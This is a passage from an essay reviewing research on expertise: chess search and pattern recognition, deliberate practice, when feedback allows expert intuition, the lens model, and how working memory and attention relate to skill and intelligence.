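This argument is weaker than it looks, because the number of sequences grows quickly with depth. If a player considers three candidate moves at each turn, cutting her time to a sixth reduces her search by only about 1.6 half-moves. If she normally looks eight half-moves ahead, she still sees more than six. Nobody knows how many extra blunders that should cause, so the increase could be small even if search is very important. Gobet admits that one cannot tell whether the increase is large without data on weaker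 players or a precise prediction. He also points out that the program caught only gross errors, whereas top players often lose through an accumulation of small ones.

De Groot's players differed little in how far they looked ahead. Campitelli and Gobet (2004), in *Adaptive expert decision making*, gave players complex positions and found that stronger players looked much further ahead. They also searched faster and considered more positions. The strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times as high as those in earlier studies. Yet when the same players had at most ten seconds to decide, their results agreed with theories based on pattern recognition. The earlier studies may have found little difference in depth because masters have no reason to search deeply when they can see the answer at once.

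### A game simple enough to model

Chess is so complex that researchers struggle to predict a particular player's moves, and they cannot directly observe how far ahead she looks. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions, so there is plenty of room for planning.

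The researchers wrote a program that plays somewhat like a person. It scores positions using features such as how close the pieces are to the centre. It explores promising continuations first, drops those that score badly, and overlooks some features at random, as an inattentive person might. The researchers then adjusted the program until its moves matched a given player's as closely as possible. They used these settings to estimate how far ahead that player looked, how often she overlooked something, and how accurately she judged positions.

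Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer features. They also played faster in the later sessions, so extra thinking time doesn't explain the deeper planning. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against their former selves. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Less accurate judgement of positions lowered the players' strength by about seven points, and the three measures don't explain the remaining 15 or so.

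The team repeated the analysis with 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Planning depth rose again and lapses fell. The app users also became better at judging positions, perhaps because they started out worse at it than the laboratory participants.

Players in both groups were experienced only by the standards of a new game, and a hundred games is very few compared with the number a chess master plays in a career. The depth estimates also depend on the program, which predicted about 41% of players' moves exactly. The program estimated that players planned four to six moves ahead, more than the players themselves reported. When the researchers made it stop once further search was unlikely to change its decision, the estimates fell, but experienced players still planned further ahead than beginners. The evidence that planning depth increases with experience is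 therefore stronger than the evidence for any specific depth.

In another experiment, the researchers gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. With more time, the players planned deeper but didn't play any better. The program's settings suggest they also overlooked more features when they had 20 seconds, which cancelled out the benefit of planning deeper. This makes it harder to use time limits to measure what search contributes, because extra time evidently changes more than the depth of search.

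### Why the two are hard to measure apart

Van Opheusden and colleagues also asked players to rebuild positions from memory, as Chase and Simon had done. Experienced players were better at rebuilding the features that the program used to judge positions. The researchers suggest that these players take in the important features faster, so they can judge more positions per second and look further ahead in the same time. If so, better recognition helped the players search deeper, and a measurement of their search depth partly reflects their skill at recognition.

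Evidence from chess makes this explanation more plausible. Chudnoff describes experiments in which strong players noticed relations between pieces, such as a check, automatically and all at once. Adding pieces to the board didn't slow them down. A player who has to look for each threat separately has to repeat the search at every position she imagines.

In *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving*, Gobet (1997) proposed several other ways stored patterns could help. A player who knows many templates can store an imagined position quickly in long-term memory, and can fill in details when her mental image of it fades. She can also search from one familiar type of position to another, rather than move by move. Gobet built these ideas into a program called SEARCH. When he gave it 150,000 chunks, which he estimated to be roughly a grandmaster's knowledge, it drew 85% of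 the moves in its search from chunks and templates, and the rest from general rules of thumb.

Stored patterns can also shorten a search, because a master who recognises an imagined position as lost can stop there. Search depth is therefore a poor measure of either recognition or simulation. A player may search deeply because recognition made each step easy, or because they failed to recognise the answer earlier. Time limits don't separate the two abilities either, because players use recognition at every step of a search, and less time gives them fewer chances to recognise something.

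Gobet and Simon answered Holding along these lines in *Pattern recognition makes search possible*. They accepted two of his criticisms of the original chunk theory, but objected that his own theory lacked key mechanisms. Chabris and Hearst doubted that anyone could settle whether recognition or search dominates, and thought the dispute might be fruitless. Gobet disagreed. He noted that programmers can vary a chess program's knowledge and its amount of search independently, and suggested experiments that give human players extra knowledge. If players who had learned new patterns and nothing else then searched deeper in the same time, at least part of what looks like better search would come from better recognition.

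## How practice and feedback build expertise, and where they fail

A chess student can practise on grandmasters' printed games. She sets up a position, covers the remaining moves, and decides what she would play before looking at the grandmaster's move. That move gives her feedback on her prediction, and if the two differ, she has something to correct.

Suppose a chess player studying a grandmaster's game tries to guess each move. She wanted to attack the black king with her queen, but the grandmaster moved a rook to the only column without pawns. She goes back and finds that Black was about to occupy that column. If she hadn't noticed the open column, her pattern lacked a cue. If she had noticed it but missed Black's reply, she stopped her simulation too early. Either way, she can revise the mental representation behind her guess and test it on the next position.

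A chess player learns less from playing a game of her own than from guessing the moves in a grandmaster's printed game. Her own game tells her whether she won, but dozens of moves contributed to that result, and her opponent's replies expose only some of the bad ones. When she guesses, she can check every move against the grandmaster's. This feedback is still imperfect, because grandmasters make mistakes and the printed moves come without reasons, so a coach or a chess program can add to it.

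Sotala describes learning in other fields in much the same way. A novice tries something, sees what happens, and forms a rough representation that predicts what would happen next time. Without feedback, a person can repeat the same mistakes for years while believing they are improving.

Long experience therefore doesn't guarantee skill. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) describes typesetters with about ten years of experience who improved by 58% to 97% over 20 weeks when their employer introduced a bonus for better work. They had evidently been working far below their limit. Effort isn't always enough either. In a study of memory for strings of digits, one person who only rehearsed the digits barely improved, while another who found an efficient way to store and retrieve them improved by more than 1,000%.

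### Thirty violinists

Ericsson and colleagues use the term deliberate practice for activities designed specifically to improve performance. The learner has to make an effort, work on a task that suits what she already knows, get immediate and informative feedback, and repeat the task or a similar one. Typically a teacher designs the activities and the learner does them alone between lessons.

Work rarely meets these conditions. In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches, and perhaps one or two of them test a particular weakness. In three hours of practice with a dedicated pitcher, he can face several hundred. Mistakes also have worse consequences at work than in practice, so people stick to methods they already know.

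The researchers studied 30 violin students at a music academy in West Berlin to test whether deliberate practice separates the best from the good. The professors nominated 14 students who might become international soloists, and ten of them took part. The researchers chose another ten from a larger group whom the professors had nominated as good students. The last ten came from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. All three groups had started at about age eight. The researchers asked each student how many hours a week they had practised alone in every year since then.

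By the age of 18, the best students had practised an average of 7,410 hours, the good students 5,301 and the future music teachers 3,420. Ten middle-aged violinists from two leading Berlin orchestras reported an average of 7,336 hours by the same age, almost as many as the best students. Ericsson and his co-authors concluded that even differences among elite performers are closely related to how much they have practised. They limited the role of inherited traits to general levels of activity and emotionality and, in some sports, physical features such as height.

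The totals depend on what people in their twenties remembered about their childhood. The students also kept a diary for a week, which showed that they had overestimated their current practice by about five hours a week. All three groups overestimated to a similar degree, which makes comparisons between them more reliable. But in the diaries, the best and the good students both practised alone for about 24 hours a week, so the evidence that the best students had practised more than the good ones comes entirely from their recollections.

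Ericsson and his co-authors' theory holds that deliberate practice is not inherently enjoyable, but the study fits this claim poorly. The students rated practising alone at 7.2 out of 10 for pleasure, above the average of 6.5 for all the activities they rated, including chores and shopping. They rated leisure higher, at 8.9, but they didn't seem to dislike practice.

### How much of the difference practice explains

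*Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara et al., 2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants to estimate the share of variance in performance that accumulated practice could explain. Variance measures how widely people's results differ, and squaring the correlation between practice and performance gives the share that practice explains.

| Field | Correlations included | Average correlation | Variance explained |
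|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 11 | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 28 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 60 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 51 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 7 | 0.05 | less than 1% |

The average correlation over all fields was 0.35, which corresponds to 12% of the variance. (Later papers cite 14%.)

These percentages describe differences between people, not the share of a person's skill that comes from practice. If every pianist in a group had practised for 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences in skill between them, even though they all needed it to learn to play.

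Practice also mattered more in predictable tasks. It explained 24% of the variance in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aviation emergency. This makes sense if practice works by refining predictions, because a learner has little to refine when the same cue calls for different responses on different occasions.

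The result for professions is much less secure than the one for games. It is based on only 321 programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers. Macnamara et al. suggest that deliberate practice may be less well defined in such work, or that some participants already knew more than others when the studies began. Either problem could make practice look less useful than it is.

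The results also depended on how researchers measured practice, which explained 20% of the variance in studies that interviewed people about their past but only 5% in studies that recorded practice as it happened. Since records should be more accurate than memories, the true relation may be weaker than the averages suggest. A correlation also doesn't prove that practice caused the skill. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that people give up what they do badly, so those who have practised most may have started with the most ability.

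Chess players offer the clearest evidence that hours of practice alone don't determine skill. Some chess masters had practised for little more than 3,000 hours, and others for more than 23,000. Starting age, intelligence and working memory may explain part of such differences.

### The dispute over what counts

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the Berlin violin study in Cleveland with three groups of 13 students. The Berlin interviewers may have known which group each student belonged to, and might have unconsciously encouraged the best students to give higher estimates. The Cleveland interviewers didn't know which group each student was in, and the students didn't know the purpose of the study or that there were different groups.

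This time the amount of practice did not rise with each level of skill. Practice was still substantially related to skill overall, but considerably less than in Berlin, where it explained about 48% of the variance. The new study was also small, with 39 students, but it had an 82% chance of detecting an effect of the size usual in music.

Ericsson answered his critics by disputing what they had counted as deliberate practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) reserves the term for individual training under a well-qualified teacher. The teacher sets a goal that the student can picture and an activity that lets her hear or see at once how far she is from it. A violinist, for example, has to imagine how a passage should sound before she can hear what is wrong with her own attempt. She then tries again, and at the next lesson the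 teacher corrects whatever she has failed to notice. Ericsson and Harwell call it purposeful practice when people design such exercises for themselves, and naïve practice when they just do the activity, as in a friendly game of tennis.

They excluded results that in their view measured neither deliberate nor purposeful practice, or that lacked a reproducible measure of performance. In the remaining studies, practice explained 29% of the variance. When they corrected for measurement error, which makes correlations look weaker than they are, the figure rose to 61%.

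The corrected figure depends heavily on the reliability of the measures, where 1 means no random error. The standard formula divides the explained variance by the product of the reliabilities of the practice and performance measures. Raising 29% to 61% requires a reliability of about 0.69 for each measure, if the two are equal. Macnamara et al. report reliabilities that are typically 0.80 or more for estimates of practice in sports and music, and 0.91 for chess ratings. If both measures had a reliability of 0.80, the correction would raise 29% to about 45%.

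The stricter definition also creates a problem for the original Berlin study, in which the researchers asked about all practice alone, whether or not a teacher had designed it. Macnamara and Maitra asked about both practice alone and teacher-designed practice. Their violinists considered teacher-designed practice less relevant to improvement, and the amount of it explained no more of the variance. Macnamara and Maitra also quote Ericsson's later papers, which define deliberate practice inconsistently. In some, a teacher must design it, while in others performers can design it themselves. In *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020) asked whether the view is viable as a testable theory.

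Waters and Gobet resolve part of the dispute in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* by separating two claims. Both sides accept the weak claim, that nobody becomes an expert without extended practice. The strong claim, that practice is all anyone needs, appears to be false in chess and music. Neither side supports the popular rule that 10,000 hours make an expert. Ericsson and Harwell write that there was no evidence for a magical number, and that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours.

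### Weather forecasters and parole officers

Violin teachers have worked out good exercises over centuries, and every wrong note is audible. Most occupations have neither such exercises nor such clear feedback. Sotala reproduces a 1992 list by the psychologist James Shanteau that divides occupations by whether their practitioners perform well or badly. Those who perform well include weather forecasters, livestock judges, test pilots, accountants, grain inspectors and chess masters. Those who perform badly include clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts and stockbrokers.

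Shanteau traced the contrast to features of the tasks. A weather forecaster applies the same criteria every day to the same kind of problem, and soon learns whether the forecast was right. She can describe both the forecast and the weather in objective terms, and use formal tools to find out why a forecast was wrong. An intelligence analyst may face different clues each time, in a case unlike any before it. Many of the questions involve subjective judgements about a society, and the analyst may never learn whether the answer was correct.

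A parole officer also gets one-sided feedback. The officer may hear when a released prisoner commits another crime, but cannot learn what a prisoner who stayed in jail would have done outside. An officer who is far too strict would see few failures and could easily take that as proof of good judgement.

It is safer to ask whether a person is an expert at a particular task than whether they belong to an expert profession, because tasks within the same occupation can provide different feedback. Waters and Gobet cite Daniel Kahneman's example of psychotherapists, who can become skilled at handling a session because the patient reacts immediately. The same therapists may be poor at predicting which patients a treatment will help in the long run, because they rarely learn the outcome.

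### When to trust an expert's intuition

Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition served them well, while Kahneman belonged to a tradition that often found experts prone to error. In a joint 2009 paper, which Sotala summarises, they agreed on when to trust expert intuition. The field must have high validity, and the expert must have had the chance to learn it through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. They wrote that sufficiently talented people will eventually develop skilled intuition under these conditions.

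Validity means how stable the relations are between the cues a person can observe and what happens later, including the results of possible actions. Kahneman and Klein rated it as fairly high in medicine and firefighting, and practically zero for predicting the future value of individual stocks and for long-term political forecasts. By this standard, a stock picker should ignore a feeling of unease he can't explain, but the lieutenant in the kitchen fire was right to take his seriously, because heat, noise and the effect of water are related to the location of a fire in stable ways.

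High validity doesn't require certainty. Kahneman and Klein count even poker as highly valid, because good moves reliably raise a player's chances.

Feedback cannot make up for a lack of validity. Waters and Gobet compare chess with roulette, where a gambler can play many rounds and learns the result of each bet within seconds. But a balanced wheel has no pattern to learn. Gamblers see patterns anyway, and a spurious pattern may feel just like a real one. An expert's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for checking whether the conditions for learning were met.

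A field can also have real regularities that its practitioners never learn. Waters and Gobet call a learning environment kind if feedback is continuous, fast and accurate, and wicked if feedback is inaccurate, which teaches people relations that don't exist. For example, a manager might give the best assignments to the recruits she liked most at the interview. They then do well, partly because of the assignments, and each year of experience strengthens her mistaken belief that she can judge people in half an hour.

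The quality of feedback can change, unlike the validity of a roulette wheel. If the manager handed out assignments at random and recorded her first impressions, she could find out whether those impressions predict anything.

### An equation for accuracy

Psychologists can quantify these ideas with the lens model, which goes back to Egon Brunswik. Suppose an assessor predicts how well 200 new employees will do their jobs. She has each person's test score, interview rating and years of experience. A year later, the employer measures everyone's performance.

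A statistician now constructs two formulas. Each one multiplies the three cues by weights and adds up the results. The weights in the first formula make it match the employees' actual performance as closely as possible. Those in the second make it match the assessor's predictions as closely as possible. The lens model equation connects the two:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All five terms are correlations:

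- r is the assessor's accuracy, the correlation between her predictions and actual performance.
- Re is the correlation between actual performance and the first formula. It measures how predictable performance is from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the assessor's predictions and the second formula. It is low if she judges similar people differently from one day to the next, or if she combines the cues in some more complicated way.
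- G is the correlation between the results of the two formulas. It equals 1 if she gives the cues the right relative weights.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if she picks up something useful that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

The equation comes from splitting both the predictions and the outcomes into the part that a formula reproduces and a remainder. Neither remainder correlates with the cues, so neither can correlate with the reproduced parts. The first term of the equation is therefore the contribution of the two reproduced parts, and the second is the contribution of the two remainders.

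Suppose Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7, G is 0.9 and C is 0. The assessor's accuracy is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Correcting her weights while remaining as inconsistent as before would raise it to 0.56. Applying her slightly wrong weights with perfect consistency would raise it to 0.72. The second formula does exactly this, so it would be much more accurate than she is even though it only copies her weights. Both changes together would raise her accuracy to 0.80.

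The assessor can't get above 0.80, the value of Re, by weighing these three cues. To raise that limit, she needs a new cue. Suppose she has the employees carry out a sample of the work, and the result correlates 0.4 with later performance but not at all with the other cues. Because the new cue is independent of the others, the squares add up, and Re becomes √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.89. A perfect judge would now reach that limit, but the assessor would reach only 0.56 if she kept judging as she did before.

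The limit applies to weighted sums, however, which can miss a great deal. In chess, whether a queen should take a knight depends on the arrangement of several other pieces, and no fixed weight for each piece can express that. A person or program that recognises such combinations may beat the formula without any new information, and C in the equation would then be positive.

### Formulas against experts

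According to Waters and Gobet, simple formulas usually predict outcomes at least as well as experts do, and often better, when both use the same cues. The psychologist Paul Meehl drew attention to such comparisons in the 1950s.

In one study of hiring, psychologists with doctorates who worked for an international consulting firm predicted people's later performance evaluations. Their predictions correlated 0.15 with the evaluations, compared with 0.32 for a formula. The formula's figure is somewhat inflated if the researchers calculated its weights from the same people they tested it on, and it would then do less well with new candidates. Even so, the psychologists did poorly. If C was zero, the lens model equation puts the product of their G and Rs at about 0.47, so wrong weights and inconsistency roughly halved the accuracy that the cues allowed.

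The formula did better than the experts, but the cues allowed only weak predictions. A correlation of 0.32 explains only about 10% of the variance in the evaluations, so the formula was also wrong about many people.

In another study, trained counsellors predicted students' end-of-year grades after interviewing each student for 45 minutes. They also had high-school grades, several aptitude tests and a four-page personal statement. A formula that used only the high-school grades and one test was more accurate. The extra information either didn't help the counsellors or distracted them from the two cues that mattered.

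Waters and Gobet offer two explanations for such results. Experts may try to be too clever and combine cues in complicated ways that rarely reflect how the cues really work. They also often give different answers when they see the same information twice, while a formula always gives the same one.

Experts keep an advantage when they know something relevant that the formula leaves out. If a fire alarm interrupted an applicant's test, the assessor can disregard the low score, but the formula counts it as usual. She has to reserve such exceptions for clear cases, because making them often would bring back the inconsistency that the formula removed. People also have to decide which cues to record, and a statistician needs the outcomes of many past cases to calculate the weights. A commander at a burning building has no list of weighted cues and no time to fill one in.

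The formulas outperform experts on average, sometimes with less information. They need neither pattern recognition nor mental simulation, the two abilities Sotala's argument is about, since a formula can be just a weighted sum of two numbers that a clerk could work out by hand. In fields where feedback is too poor for people to develop much expertise, a formula can beat them just by being consistent.

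## Working memory, attention and long-term memory as sources of individual differences

Practice explains only part of the difference in skill between people, even in chess and music. Sotala describes research by Gary McPherson and James Renwick on children learning musical instruments. Some of the children made far fewer mistakes the second time they played through a piece, which McPherson and Renwick took as a sign that these children remembered their first attempt well enough to learn from its errors. Slower learners either didn't notice their mistakes or had forgotten them by the next attempt.

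A child who corrects a wrong note needs attention control to monitor her playing, working memory to keep the intended note in mind while she hears a different one, and long-term memory to recall the mistake when she reaches the same bar again. Children who already played another instrument learned faster. McPherson and Renwick suggest that these children could read music automatically, which freed their working memory for the new instrument. How much working memory a person has to spare depends partly on what she has already learned, so psychologists try to measure attention and memory with material that nobody has practised.

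### How psychologists test the three abilities

Operation span is a common test of working memory. A person works out a sum such as (1 × 2) + 1 and judges whether the number on the next screen is the right answer. A letter then appears for one second, followed by another sum and another letter. After three to seven letters, the person has to select them in the order they appeared.

In the operation span task, the sums make it hard to keep repeating the letters. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* describes a theory that people can actively hold about four items, and that the sums take up some of that room and push letters out. The person then has to retrieve the missing letters from long-term memory, so on this theory operation span measures a mixture of abilities.

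Psychologists can test attention control with the antisaccade task. A sign flashes on one side of a screen, then a letter appears on the other side for a tenth of a second before something else covers it. The flash attracts the eye, and a person who looks at it will probably miss the letter.

The paired-associates test measures long-term memory, specifically how well a person stores and retrieves words she has just learned. She sees ten pairs of unrelated words, each pair for two seconds. She then sees one word from each pair, in a new order, and types its partner. Knowing many chess patterns, as a master does, would not help with this task.

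A further test measures how many items a person can hold at once. She briefly sees six coloured squares. A moment later one square reappears, and she decides whether its colour has changed. Suppose she can hold *K* of the *N* squares. With probability *K*/*N*, the square that reappears is one she remembers, and she answers correctly. Otherwise she guesses "changed" with some probability *g*. Her rates of answering "changed" are then:

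- when the colour did change: *H* = *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*)*g*
- when it did not: *F* = (1 − *K*/*N*)*g*

Subtracting the second from the first removes the guesses and gives *K* = *N*(*H* − *F*). If she answers "changed" on 70% of the trials with a change and 35% of those without one, she holds about 6 × (0.70 − 0.35) = 2.1 squares.

### What several tests have in common

A person who is bad at arithmetic may do badly at operation span even if she has a good working memory. Researchers therefore give several tests with different content and use the variation the scores share to infer a latent variable, a quantity they cannot measure directly.

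Unsworth, Fukuda and colleagues (2014), in *Working memory and fluid intelligence*, used operation span and two similar tests. In reading span, people judged sentences instead of sums while remembering letters. In symmetry span, they judged whether patterns were symmetrical while remembering the positions of red squares. Scores on operation span correlated 0.72 with reading span and 0.56 with symmetry span, and reading span correlated 0.52 with symmetry span.

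If these tests share only a single latent variable, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings, where a test's loading is its correlation with the latent variable. The three correlations between the tests are then enough to find all three loadings. For operation span, the square of the loading is 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.52, or about 0.78, so the loading is 0.88. The same method gives about 0.82 for reading span and 0.64 for symmetry span.

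Researchers have to judge from the content of the tests whether "working memory" is the right name for the latent variable, because the calculation doesn't identify it. Operation span and reading span both use letters, for example, so some of what they share may be an ability to remember letters.

### Explaining the link with reasoning

Sotala relies on a study in which Unsworth and colleagues examined why people who do well on working-memory tests also tend to have high fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar reasoning problems. In one test of fluid intelligence, a person sees a grid of nine geometric patterns with one missing and chooses the pattern that completes it. Earlier research had put the correlation between latent variables for working memory and fluid intelligence at about 0.72. Unsworth and colleagues found that attention control, capacity (the number of items a person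 can hold at once) and retrieval from long-term memory each explained only part of this link.

Unsworth and colleagues therefore measured all of them in the same 171 adults, aged 18 to 35, recruited from the University of Oregon and the surrounding community. Over three sessions, each person completed the three span tests, seven measures of capacity, and three measures each of attention control, long-term memory and fluid intelligence.

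The researchers then built a structural equation model, a set of equations that connects latent variables to one another and to the test scores. In their model, span could be related to fluid intelligence directly, and indirectly through capacity, attention control and retrieval. If these three abilities explained the whole relation, the direct link should disappear once the model included them.

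In this study, span and fluid intelligence correlated 0.57, but the direct link between them fell to roughly zero when the researchers took the three abilities into account. They could delete that link without making the model fit any worse, but deleting any of the indirect links made the fit significantly worse.

Capacity, attention control and retrieval together accounted for 78% of the variance in fluid intelligence. All three shared 38 percentage points of this, which therefore cannot be attributed to any one of them. Retrieval alone accounted for 17 points, by far the largest separate contribution.

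People can also reach similar results with different strengths. When the researchers grouped participants with similar profiles, one group of 30 had good capacity and attention control but rather weak retrieval, and another of 35 had good retrieval but low capacity. Both groups scored close to the average on fluid intelligence.

The 78% figure is less certain than it looks, because two of the three attention tests had a reliability of only 0.22, so more than three-quarters of the variation in their scores was random error. The researchers argue that latent variables partly correct for this, and that both tests still correlated with many others. But one of these tests compared how many coloured squares people could remember out of four and out of eight. Its close similarity to the capacity tests could have made attention control and capacity look more closely related than they are.

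Other studies explain the link between working memory and fluid intelligence differently. In *What's So Special About Working Memory?*, a study of 383 people, retrieval from long-term memory was the strongest predictor of fluid intelligence. *There's more to the working memory capacity-fluid intelligence relationship than just secondary memory* reports that working memory and retrieval each explained some differences in fluid intelligence that the other didn't. Shipstead, Lindsey and colleagues (2014) found that short-term storage and retrieval fully explained the link, with no separate contribution from attention control. Retrieval matters in all of these results, but the role of attention control is much less certain.

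None of these studies measured how fast people learn a profession or a game. People who solve more puzzles may well learn chess faster, but showing this would require separate evidence.

### Is attention control a single ability?

If attention control is a general ability, people who resist distraction well in one task should also do so in others. The Stroop task is a standard measure of attention control. A person sees the word "green" in red ink and has to name the ink colour. Researchers take her average time when the word and colour conflict and subtract her average time when they match, so that they don't mistake general speed for good attention control.

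The subtraction also removes much of the real difference between people and leaves the random error. Suppose both averages have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.87. If they vary equally between people, the reliability of the difference is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. Two difference scores this unreliable would correlate weakly even if they measured the same ability.

People also differ in how they trade speed for accuracy. A cautious person may be slow on the conflicting words and make no mistakes, while another answers quickly and gets several wrong. If the test is scored only on time, the second person will appear to have better attention.

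The psychologist Randall Engle and his colleagues blame such problems for the weak correlations between attention tests. Burgoyne and Engle (2020) argue that working memory and fluid intelligence are related because both require attention control. Christopher Draheim, who worked with Engle, developed tests that give people less time after a correct answer and more time after a mistake, so the deadline settles near the limit of what each person can do. Scores on the new tests correlated strongly enough to be consistent with a single attention-control ability.

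Rey-Mermet, Singmann and Oberauer (2025) object in *Neither measurement error nor speed–accuracy trade-offs explain the difficulty of establishing attentional control* that these deadlines measure how quickly and accurately a person does the whole task, so someone who is fast at everything would score well without being especially good at ignoring distractions. The same objection applies to the antisaccade task, the only reliable attention test that Unsworth and colleagues used. It has no easy condition whose score can be subtracted, so a person who reads briefly flashed letters well has an advantage.

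Rey-Mermet and her co-authors dealt with error and caution differently. They used a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up to a threshold. A cautious person has a higher threshold, so she answers more slowly but makes fewer mistakes. Researchers fit the model to all of a person's response times and errors to estimate separately how fast she processes information and how cautious she is. The team also estimated everyone's values together, which reduces the effect of random error in any one person's data.

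Rey-Mermet's team reanalysed six datasets from young and older adults, each with three to eight attention tasks. The measures of attention control still didn't correlate with one another, and the team found no common latent variable. An earlier analysis by Craig Hedge and colleagues, which they describe, had a similar result. People who were cautious in one Stroop-like task tended to be cautious in others, with an average correlation of 0.54, but the average correlation for the ability to handle conflicting information was 0.04.

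However, Robison, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures*, gave 255 students 24 tests, including six of attention control, and repeated them two weeks later. The estimates of each ability were highly reliable, and the relations between the tests stayed the same. The paper also cites a meta-analysis of several decades of studies that found a coherent attention-control variable, though Rey-Mermet and colleagues point out that researchers may have been more likely to publish studies in which models with such a variable worked.

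It therefore seems possible to rank people reliably on tests of attention control, but critics suspect the ranking mostly reflects processing speed. Some defenders of attention control no longer describe it as one simple ability. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity* divides it into at least three parts: keeping a goal in mind, resisting interference and letting go of outdated information. In *Working Memory and Executive Attention*, Engle revised his earlier account and now argues that working-memory tests mainly measure how well people maintain information, while tests of fluid intelligence mainly measure how well they let go of it. In a pattern puzzle, for example, a person has to abandon a rule that looked promising before she can find the right one.

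### How S.F. remembered 80 digits

Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. A student known as S.F. practised until he could repeat about 80. He was a keen runner and learned to hear groups of digits as running times, so 3, 5, 8 might become a mile in 3 minutes 58 seconds.

Grouping alone cannot explain S.F.'s performance. Eighty digits in groups of four make 20 groups, far more than anyone can hold in working memory. He must have kept most of them in long-term memory and used some system to recall them in order. When the researchers gave him letters instead of digits, his memory was ordinary again, so practice had not enlarged his working memory in general.

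The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch described a skill they called long-term working memory. A person with this skill quickly stores new information in long-term memory and links it to retrieval cues, so her working memory only has to hold the cues. Chess templates work similarly, which helps explain why masters forget so little when another task interrupts them.

According to Unsworth and colleagues, Ericsson and his co-authors went further and argued that these memory skills, rather than differences in capacity or attention control, explain why working-memory tests predict other abilities. The Oregon results only partly support this, because retrieval made the largest separate contribution to fluid intelligence, but capacity and attention control also contributed.

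The theory is more convincing for experts in their own field. According to Sotala, Ericsson believed that general intelligence eventually stops mattering in fields with clear standards and well-developed training, because experts can rely on the specialised mental representations they have built. If he was right, basic abilities may affect how quickly a pianist or chess player becomes skilled, but should make little difference among players who are already skilled.

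### Does ability still matter among the skilled?

Sight-reading, in which a pianist plays a piece she has never seen, is a good test of this claim. She can recognise familiar chords and rhythms, but she also has to look ahead while her hands play the notes she has just read. Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick measured the working memory and past practice of pianists of widely varying skill. Practice explained much more of the differences in their sight-reading than working memory did. But pianists with better working memory still tended to sight-read better after the researchers took practice into account, and this advantage did not seem to disappear among those who had practised most.

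Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies of chess and found that people with higher scores on cognitive tests tended to be somewhat better players. Fluid intelligence was more strongly related to chess skill among children and less skilled players than among adults and highly skilled players. Ericsson would expect this if players gradually come to rely more on stored patterns and less on general reasoning.

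However, cognitive ability may still matter among chess masters even if it correlates only weakly with their skill, because strong players are a selected group. If people of lower ability are more likely to give up chess or never reach a high level, those who remain will differ less in ability, which will weaken the correlation even if ability helps each player just as much. The less able players who do reach a high level may also have practised more, which would weaken it further.

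Following the same players over time partly avoids this problem. Nemanja Vaci and colleagues tracked chess players' careers and found that more intelligent players improved faster with the same amount of practice, reached a higher peak, and kept more of their skill in old age. These results count against the view that ability matters only at the start, though people who learn quickly may also differ in other ways, such as how well they choose what to study.

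### Prodigies and the top 1%

Child prodigies reach the level of an adult professional before adolescence, when they have had far less time to practise. Sotala cites research by Joanne Ruthsatz and colleagues, who attribute prodigies' skills largely to high general intelligence, exceptional working memory and close attention to detail. These traits resemble the abilities that Unsworth and colleagues measured.

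Prodigies are so rare that such studies can include only a handful, all of them children whom adults have already singled out for their success. The studies cannot show how many children with equally good working memories never became prodigies, or how much the prodigies owe to an early start and devoted parents. They do suggest that people differ greatly in how fast they learn, because the children cannot have caught up with professionals through hours of practice alone.

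The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth covers far more people. Its researchers identified over 5,000 exceptionally able young people between 1972 and 1997 and followed them into adulthood. Despite the study's name, many of the participants were more talented verbally than mathematically. Sotala uses it to ask whether differences within the top 1% in ability still make a difference in life:

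| Group | Doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | not given | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | not given | not given | 19% |

People in the highest quarter were twice as likely to hold a patent as those in the lowest quarter, even though both groups were far above average. The relative difference in tenure is even larger, but it depends on very few people. In a group of 500, a rate of 0.4% is two professors, so one or two appointments could change the ratio a lot.

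Comparing people within the study avoids the most obvious selection effect, since all of them had scored high enough to enter it, but other selection effects remain. Families who support a gifted child may raise both her test score and her chances of a doctorate, and universities use similar tests when they admit students. Doctorates and patents also depend on what people want to do. The figures make it unlikely that extra ability stops being useful somewhere in the top 1%, but they don't show how much of the advantage comes from learning faster.

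### What training working memory does

The evidence so far is mostly correlational, so it cannot show that better working memory makes people reason or learn better. The obvious experiment is to train people's working memory and see whether other abilities improve.

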